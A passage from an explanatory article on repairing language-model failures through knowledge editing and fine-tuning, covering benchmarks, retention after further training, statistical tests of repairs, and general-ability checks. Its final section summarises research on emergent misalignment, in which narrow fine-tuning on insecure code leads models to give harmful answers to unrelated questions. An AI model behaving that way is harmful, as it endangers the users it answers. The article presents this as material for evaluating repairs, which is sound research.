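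The first possibility is plausible. Allyson Ettinger found in 2020 that BERT, an early language model, completed "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with many of the same words. BERT is much older and smaller than Llama 3, so its mistakes are weak evidence about newer models. Many of these edits also state falsehoods. Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, so a model that ignored the edit could complete the negated sentence with "English" and be right.

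The true-or-false results also need care because every correct answer was "true". A model inclined to say "false" would do badly even if the edit had worked. Guessing would score about 50%, so Qwen's scores of around 14% suggest a consistent tendency to answer "false". The old fact could have caused this, but so could the prompt, which told the model to be a strict fact-checker. The scoring also made the results look somewhat worse, because it left out statements that a model judged true both before and after the edit but kept those it judged true before and false after.

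In one case, the two measures disagreed in the other direction. After editing with a method called EMMET, Qwen gave only 38.2% of the new MQuAKE answers but judged 74.1% of the statements true. A high reliability score therefore doesn't show that a model will treat the new statement as true in other contexts. It is still unknown whether edited facts are worse in this respect than facts from the original training.

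### Questions that take two steps

Portability is whether the model can work out other facts from the edited one, whereas paraphrases and negations test only the edited fact itself. Two benchmarks introduced in 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, test portability. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the British prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer. To answer "Who is the spouse of the British prime minister?", the model has to combine the new fact with an older one, that Starmer is married to Victoria Starmer.

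MQuAKE consists of questions like this, with up to four steps. RippleEdits also has questions about other consequences of an edit and about facts the model should have retained. Both benchmarks accept a response if the right answer appears anywhere in the first part of the text, so a response can pass by mentioning the answer by chance. In one example, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian parliament and passed because it then added that De Gasperi was born in Rome.

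Pohl and colleagues ran both benchmarks on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, making 16 edits at a time. On MQuAKE, the unedited model scored 5.0%, MEMIT scored 15.3%, and putting the new facts in the prompt scored 19.8%. On RippleEdits, the unedited model scored 54.3% by this method of scoring, higher than with any of the four editing methods they tried.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, investigated why ROME has trouble with two-step questions. One of their examples is "Which country is the world's tallest building in?" An edit can change the first step by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, which changes the answer to France. It can also change the second step by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain.

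GPT-J was edited at layer 5 and prompted to answer immediately, without written reasoning. After edits to the fact used in the first step, the model correctly answered 92.5% of questions about that fact and 90.8% of questions about the other step, but only 28.3% of the two-step questions. After edits to the fact used in the second step, it correctly answered 3.9% of the two-step questions.

He and colleagues attribute part of this to timing. The model has to identify the Burj Khalifa in its earlier layers and look up the country in later ones. If the edit is in layer 5, the model may have passed it before it has identified the building. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised the second figure to 10.0% but lowered the first to 3.3%. Edits in later layers also worked less well when the question was reworded, because the keys for two wordings of the same question differ more there.

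An edit can also make the model too likely to give the edited answer, even when the question asks for a fact that depends on it. Asked for the country, the model may say "Eiffel Tower". When the researchers removed this intermediate answer from the model's options, the model got more of the final answers right. They calculated that the intermediate answer had blocked 29.8% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3.2% before any edit.

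Their remedy, which they call redundant editing, puts the same fact into several layers. Specificity in this table is their measure of how well the model keeps its answers about neighbouring subjects:

| Edited layers | Two-step accuracy, first step edited | Two-step accuracy, second step edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
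| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

The average nearly doubles, but all the improvement comes from edits to the second step, where the final answer is the one the researchers had just inserted. A model that said "Spain" whenever it was asked for a country would get those questions right without any reasoning, and a specificity of 17% suggests that the edited answers also appear where they don't belong. When the first step was edited, the model had to work out the final answer from the inserted one, and it did slightly worse than before. Asking which country the world's longest river is in would help show whether the model had combined two facts or just learned to say "Spain".

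Reversing a fact is another kind of inference. Guo and colleagues found that editing a fact in one direction barely changed LLaDA's accuracy on reversed questions, which went from 22.4% to 22.5%. Accuracy reached 63.2% only when they also edited the reverse direction, which meant the developer supplied the inference instead of the model making it.

### Training a model to reason from new facts

One response to these failures is to put new facts in the model's prompt instead of writing each one into the weights. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model once to reason from any new fact given this way. Its system, CoT2Edit, stores the facts outside the model and looks up the most relevant one for each question. For the question about the prime minister's spouse, it would retrieve the fact about Starmer, and the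 model would write out the two steps before answering.

The model first learns from solutions written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for reaching the right answer in the expected format. The training material includes 2,000 MQuAKE items, about 1,000 passages of ordinary text and about 10,000 generated examples. On CounterFact, Llama 3 8B gave the edited answer 93.6% of the time with this training and 55.1% without it.

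These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | AlphaEdit | CoT2Edit |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edited questions | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| CounterFact, reworded questions | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| MQuAKE, edited questions | 97.1% | 99.95% |
| MQuAKE, "neighbourhood success" | 73.6% | 92.0% |
| ZsRE, locality | 30.7% | 73.1% |

Fu and colleagues interpret the higher "neighbourhood success" on MQuAKE as better multi-step reasoning. But the first 2,000 MQuAKE items were in the training data, and the researchers don't say in their main account of the experiments whether they left these out of the test, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. The gains on reworded CounterFact questions don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't train on that benchmark.

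CoT2Edit's performance also held up with 20,000 to 30,000 facts, which answers the objection about large numbers of edits. The model's weights stay fixed after the initial training, so new facts can't overwrite earlier ones. In a separate test on changing the sentiment of responses, CoT2Edit's score fell only from 87.3% with 1,000 edits to 85.2% with 10,000, while AlphaEdit's fell from 76.1% to 53.1%.

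The main experiments do not include QAEdit, negated statements or true-or-false questions, so they do not address those objections. Locality is also lower than for simpler methods that put facts in the prompt, several of which scored 100% on ZsRE. The model has learned here to use a fact when the system supplies it, so if the search returns the wrong fact, or none, the model can rely only on its old knowledge.

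### Fine-tuning after an edit

Developers often train a model further after repairing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how this affects edits. They chose 50 facts a model knew well, replaced them with false ones, and confirmed that every edit had worked. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, after removing any text that shared important words with the edited facts. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts the model had learned in its original training.

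This is how much Llama 3 8B retained after fine-tuning on instructions and responses:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN, which trains an editor network as MEND does, has similar scores in the two columns, but this doesn't show that its edits are as durable as original knowledge. According to Wen and Zhang, the original facts fell from 100% to about 80% during the edit and then stayed there. The edited facts were still at 100% when fine-tuning began, so all of their loss came from fine-tuning.

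A model's confidence in an edit is a poor predictor of how long the edit will last. After ROME edited the older, smaller GPT-2 XL to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. Before the edit, it had given "Microsoft" only 25.8%. The model was then trained further on unrelated web text. After less than half a pass through that text, the probability of "Apple" had fallen to 29.7%, and after two passes "Apple" was no longer among the top three answers. The most likely answer was then "Intel", not "Microsoft", so someone who checked only whether the original answer had come back would miss this failure.

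How well an edit lasts also depends on the type of later training. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits lasted worst when the new material was web text, film reviews or instructions, but they lasted better than the other methods' edits when it was a list of short facts in the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to the format in which it was inserted, whereas the original training presented each fact in many ways.

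Fine-tuning only layers far from the edited one helps preserve edits. When researchers edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the model lost more edits if they then fine-tuned only a few layers around layer 10 than if they fine-tuned layers further away. In another experiment, they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, and the edits lasted as well as the original facts. However, restricting fine-tuning in this way makes training take longer and leaves the model less room to learn new material. If edits were spread over many layers, few layers would be left to train.

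These experiments checked only whether the model still completed the original prompt with the new answer. Its ability to handle rewordings or two-step questions might fade sooner. Further training can't erase facts stored outside the weights, as in CoT2Edit, but it could weaken the model's trained ability to reason from them. Fu and colleagues don't report testing that ability after further training.

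## Do repairs improve knowledge beyond the repaired items?

A repair can still work after the questions are reworded and the model is trained further, but change only the answers to the saved questions. To check whether it generalizes, a developer can score the model on the saved failures, held-out questions with the same failure mode, a different benchmark of the same knowledge, and unrelated tasks.

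Each score needs to be compared with that of the unrepaired model and that of a copy trained in the same way on the same number of randomly chosen examples, because almost any training on questions and answers can raise a score. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that trains small models automatically. One of them was a version of Llama 3.2 3B that had not been trained to follow instructions. It scored 5.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, because it continued the text or wrote new questions instead of choosing an answer. The system raised its score to 72.6%, but a phase the researchers call "format learning" had already brought it to 61.3%. Random examples in the right format would probably have produced much of that gain.

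For a repair of the car-wash failure, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Questions | Unrepaired | Trained on random examples | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved failures | 8% | 20% | 95% |
| Held-out, same failure mode | 40% | 46% | 58% |
| Another commonsense benchmark | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Unrelated tasks | 70% | 70% | 69% |

The repaired model gained 18 points on the held-out questions, and training on random examples accounts for six of them. The other 12 are evidence that the repair also fixed new cases of the same error. On the other benchmark, the repaired model and the model trained on random examples both gained three points, so using the saved failures made no difference there.

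### Counting the answers that changed

An overall benchmark score doesn't show whether a repair helped beyond the repaired items. If a repair corrects 20 of the CommonsenseVIS model's failures and changes no other answers, the model's score on the 1,221 validation questions rises by 1.6 points, but its accuracy on the other 1,201 stays at 72.2%.

Leaving the saved questions out of only the second score creates a different error. The score would appear to rise from 71.0% of 1,221 questions to 72.2% of 1,201 with no new right answers, so both models have to answer the same questions.

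Suppose the developer has 200 held-out questions with the same failure mode. The original model gets 120 right. The repair fixes 30 answers and breaks 12, so the repaired model gets 138 right, a gain of nine points. Only the 42 changed answers say anything about which model is better. If the repair had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a break as a fix, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

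$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{42}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{42} \approx 0.008.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. With $b$ fixes, $c$ breaks and $n$ questions, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which here runs from 2.8 to 15.2 percentage points. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated 120 and 138 as results from two separate groups of questions, the p-value would be about 0.06, and the gain might pass for chance.

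The same test can compare the repaired model with the one trained on random examples. Suppose training on random examples brings the total to 134. The repaired model alone is right on 20 questions, and the other model alone is right on 16. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time. The developer could say that training helped on this failure mode, but not that training on the saved failures helped more than training on random examples.

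The calculation assumes that the answers change independently. If the 200 questions are 40 families of five variants, one lesson might fix a whole family, and 30 fixed answers might represent only six independent fixes. The developer should then compare families instead of single questions. The 12 broken answers are also worth reading, because if they are all like the gift-card question, the model has learned to prefer driving.

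The held-out set also has to include questions the original model answers correctly. Otherwise the test misses most of the correct answers that the repair breaks, and regression to the mean looks like improvement.

### Training on failures that ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues trained two models on the failures from ProbeLLM, their automated search. They mixed in questions that each model had answered correctly, so that it would not forget how to answer them, and they varied the total number of examples.

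Their training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the standard form of GRPO, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If two of the eight answers are right, each has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the rewards give the training nothing to reinforce. The method mainly strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time. It is a poor way to teach a fact the model lacks.

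Both models improved on a set of error-prone questions as the number of training examples grew to about 150 or 200. With more examples, their scores fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets contained many redundant failures, which pushed the models towards narrow patterns. Scores on a general set of benchmark questions stayed stable.

How much the first result shows about knowledge beyond the repaired items depends on how the researchers separated the training and test questions. According to the paper's appendix, the general questions came from the "remaining portions" of the existing benchmarks, so they were held out. The appendix describes the error-prone test set only as questions with high error rates that ProbeLLM had found. It doesn't say that these questions were absent from the training set, or that variants of one question stayed on the same side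 of the split. Even if the two sets shared no questions, they could have contained close variants of the same question from ProbeLLM's local search.

The gain on error-prone questions could therefore come from corrected items, corrected variants or better handling of the failure mode. The unrepaired models had failed most of these questions, so they had few correct answers that repair could undo. The researchers also do not report a comparison with a model trained on random examples.

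"Stable" on the general questions means that the training did no measurable harm but also produced no measurable gain, even though these questions came from the benchmarks that had supplied ProbeLLM's starting questions. A small gain could have gone unnoticed. If 4% of the general questions shared the repaired failure modes and training corrected the answers to half of them, the score would rise by two percentage points, which is hard to tell from chance on a few hundred questions.

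### Correcting judgements about what is plausible

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which were already old in 2023, to judge whether short statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are true or false. The models did poorly at first, so they fine-tuned them on the task. They then compared two ways of repairing the remaining mistakes, further fine-tuning and a version of MEMIT that can take its key from the subject, the verb or the object.

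The researchers chose the settings for each method on one group of statements and kept them for a second group. On the second group, the edited GPT-2 XL beat the best fine-tuned version by 10.97 F1 points on one dataset and 10.73 on the other. F1 combines the share of statements a model calls true that are true with the share of true statements it finds.

What carried over from one group to the other was the choice of settings. Gupta and colleagues edited the model's wrong answers in the second group too, and then scored that whole group. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $E$ the share of wrong answers that the repair corrects and $R$ the share of right answers that it breaks, the new accuracy is

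$$a' = a(1-R) + (1-a)E.$$

With an original accuracy of 75%, $E$ of 80% and $R$ of 10%, accuracy rises to 87.5%. But the model had already judged every unedited statement correctly, so any change to those judgments is a loss. A gain on this score therefore can't show that an edit corrected mistakes it didn't target.

The better evidence comes from a separate set of statements that the researchers used only for testing. They took statements that both models had judged wrongly and had GPT-3 write related ones. For "Sunglasses block sun", which is true, the tests include:

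| Test | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour that should change | Shades block sun | True |
| Paraphrase | Sunglasses obstruct the sun's light | True |
| Neighbour that should not change | Sunglasses block rain | The same answer as before |
| Reasoning | Sunglasses have dark lenses | True |

The edited models' good results on the neighbours and paraphrases are evidence of generality and locality. The reasoning test is a less convincing test of portability. Its statements are reasons for the edited judgement rather than consequences of it, and a model could know that sunglasses have dark lenses without using the edit. The intended answer is also always "true", so an edit that made the model say "true" more often would raise its score.

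Some of the statements are wrong as well. The dataset marks "Furnishings make noise" as false, and one reasoning item for it is "Inanimate objects cannot make noise". A model would fail this item if it correctly answered that some inanimate objects, such as alarm clocks, make noise. Asking whether the furniture in an empty room could wake someone would be a better test of what follows from the edit.

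### Did learning from failures beat ordinary training?

Atreja and colleagues ran a comparison much closer to the one with random examples. They tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To simulate a model in use, they added typos, distracting numbers, false premises and other faults to many of the problems. Their system, Pioneer Agent, then analyzed the failures, discarded problems that would teach wrong lessons, and built a training set around the rest.

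The researchers supplied correct answers for every method, so the results depend on which examples each one used. These are the scores on 572 held-out problems:

| Training examples | All problems | With added faults | Without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| All logged problems, 40% of them misleading | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Logged problems plus random clean ones | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
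| Clean problems only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Pioneer Agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Pioneer Agent's selection raised the score by 15.6 points, but clean problems alone raised it by 14.6, a difference of about six problems out of 572. If the two models had disagreed on 50 problems, a 28 to 22 split would produce that difference, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

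Atreja and colleagues suggest that training on some faulty problems made the model more robust. The table doesn't support this well, because Pioneer Agent's model did slightly worse on problems with added faults than the model trained only on clean problems, and its advantage came from ordinary problems. Filtering the logs did help, since the model trained on the unfiltered logs scored almost eight points lower.

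Pioneer Agent applies a more limited test when it repairs a model already in use. By default, the new model must get at least 96% of the logged failures right and no more than two of a sample of earlier successes wrong. Because the training data includes corrected versions of those failures, passing shows high reliability and limited damage, but not that the model has learned anything it can use on new questions.

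In their one result across benchmarks, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems from MBPP, and its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems written by other people, rose from 71.3% to 92.7%. That is about 35 more problems solved. The system used the HumanEval score to choose among four rounds of training, so the final figure is probably a little too high. The training problems were ordinary ones rather than saved failures, and they are basic enough that part of the gain may have come from learning to write code in the form the tests expect.

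### Missing facts and bad habits

Missing facts seem to be harder to repair with this kind of training. On TriviaQA, the same small Llama model went from about 0% to 48.6% over nine rounds, but it started near zero because it didn't answer in the expected form. Trivia facts are largely independent of one another, so learning who wrote one novel doesn't help a model name the capital of Peru. Most of the gain on held-out questions therefore probably came from facts the model already had.

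Pioneer Agent attributed the remaining errors to how little a 3-billion-parameter model can know. This is plausible, but it is the training system's own diagnosis. A simple check would be to give the model a passage containing the answer to each question it failed. If it lacks only the fact, it should then succeed. The 48.6% score is also not a firm upper limit. In a different experiment, the same model reached 76.1% on another set of questions made from TriviaQA, although the researchers warn against comparing the two scores directly.

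Other failures have little to do with missing facts. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) worked with Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. They argue that such models often fail at long software tasks within their ability because they repeat failed steps or declare the job finished too early. These habits could affect almost any task, so correcting them could help with tasks outside the training set.

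The researchers divided each training example's text into context, thinking and actions. They trained the model to reproduce only the actions, such as calling a tool or ending its turn, and added a penalty to keep its thinking close to the original. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. They also report that the model kept its reasoning, coding, instruction-following, long-text and vision abilities.

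The 8.4-point gain is on a separate benchmark, so it is stronger evidence of a wider improvement than a score on saved failures. But a higher total doesn't by itself show that repeated steps became rarer. Versions of the model that differed more from the original solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks. If the researchers used those scores to decide which version to release, the 8.4-point gain somewhat overstates the improvement.

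The study also shows how a repair can disappear after training. Developers often train a small separate set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, and then add it to the model. The released model stores each weight with limited precision. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so a weight that training moved from 1 to 1.0001 rounds back to 1. Sandha and colleagues found that a typical change in their adapter was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring BF16 values. Rounding removed about two-thirds of the update, measured by its overall size, and 93% of it in a more compressed release.

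They solved this by rounding the weights at every training step, so that training measured the model users would run. An ordinary adapter, trained on the same data with the same objective, lost most of its benchmark gain after the merge. A developer should therefore run all four sets of questions on the released model, because the version in training may behave differently.

### General ability after many edits

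Sequential edits can badly damage a model. The QAEdit tests showed this for the edited facts, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested other abilities in *FisherEdit*. They made about 1,000 edits to a version of Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, then tested it on programming, science questions, common sense and following instructions. After editing with AlphaEdit, scores fell noticeably on HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

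AlphaEdit is meant to avoid directions the model already uses, but Yang and colleagues found that its default settings exclude only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in a layer. When they turned this protection off, the editing scores barely changed. Most of AlphaEdit's stability came from the term that keeps the whole weight change small. Excluding more directions improved locality but made the edits less successful.

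Their own method, FisherEdit, penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the model's predictions:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2, \qquad F_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2.$$

$\Delta_{ij}$ is the change to one weight, and $F_{ij}$ measures how sensitive the loss $L_t$ is to that weight, averaged over $N$ sample questions. Suppose equal changes to two weights would have the same effect on the edited answer, and their sensitivities are 4 and 1. The edit with the smallest estimated effect on $L_t$ makes a fifth of the total change in the more sensitive weight and four-fifths in the other.

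With FisherEdit, scores on all six general tests stayed stable. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 2.6%, from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. AlphaEdit's increase was larger. FisherEdit's advantage in locality is less certain. It led AlphaEdit by 2.4 points in the main experiment, but by only 0.2 points on average when the researchers repeated the test with the edits in three different orders.

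This experiment used edits from CounterFact, whose new facts are deliberately false. Learning them could not have raised a model's score on any general test, so the results can show harm but not wider learning.

In some studies, many edits did little harm. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) made up to 2,000 edits at once in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream and measured average accuracy on six language and knowledge tests. LLaDA's average never fell more than 0.1 points below its original 76.3%. Dream's largest drop was 2.5 points, after 500 edits, and its average was back above the original after 2,000.

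An average can hide changes in opposite directions. In one experiment, Dream's average score rose by a point after editing, but its score on one language inference test fell from 69% to 62%, while its score for recognising grammatical sentences rose from 71% to 78%. Either change might be due to chance.

Park and Jo also compared their adapted version of MEMIT with fine-tuning on the same 500 CounterFact facts, limiting how much fine-tuning could change LLaDA:

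| Method | Reliability | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99% | 28% |
| Adapted MEMIT | 91% | 56% |
| Adapted MEMIT, corrected for long answers | 95% | 64% |

After fine-tuning, LLaDA gave the new answer to almost all of the saved prompts but only just over a quarter of the reworded ones. Its average on the six general tests was 76.2%, almost exactly what it had been before. A developer who checked only the saved prompts and the general tests would therefore miss the failures on reworded prompts.

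Single edits can also be harmless on average but occasionally disastrous. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then reversed each edit. In most cases, perplexity hardly changed after either the edit or the reversal. But a few edits with ROME made the whole model collapse, which never happened with MEMIT. A developer using ROME would need to check the model after each edit.

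### When narrow training changes other behavior

Tests of knowledge can miss changes in how a model behaves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, the training examples were code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of internal structures left by earlier safety training.

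In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since the trained models behave much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's activations on the question text alone, before the narrow training. They also found that training shifted the activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test prompts, which may help explain how the misalignment spreads.

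None of the alternative learning schedules clearly made the model better behaved while fitting the training examples equally well. This suggests that the side effect is hard to remove just by adjusting how fast the model learns, although the schedules were tested on only one narrow task.

These studies show that narrow training can affect a model's behavior well beyond its subject, even when the model fails to apply repaired facts to a reworded question. The unrelated tasks should therefore include open-ended requests, some of which the model ought to refuse, as well as multiple-choice questions. The effect is uneven, so Zhang and colleagues' results are also a reason to check the answers to individual requests, since a few very bad ones might barely change the average. The studies don't show that training on corrected commonsense answers, which are very different from insecure code, would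 make a model harmful.
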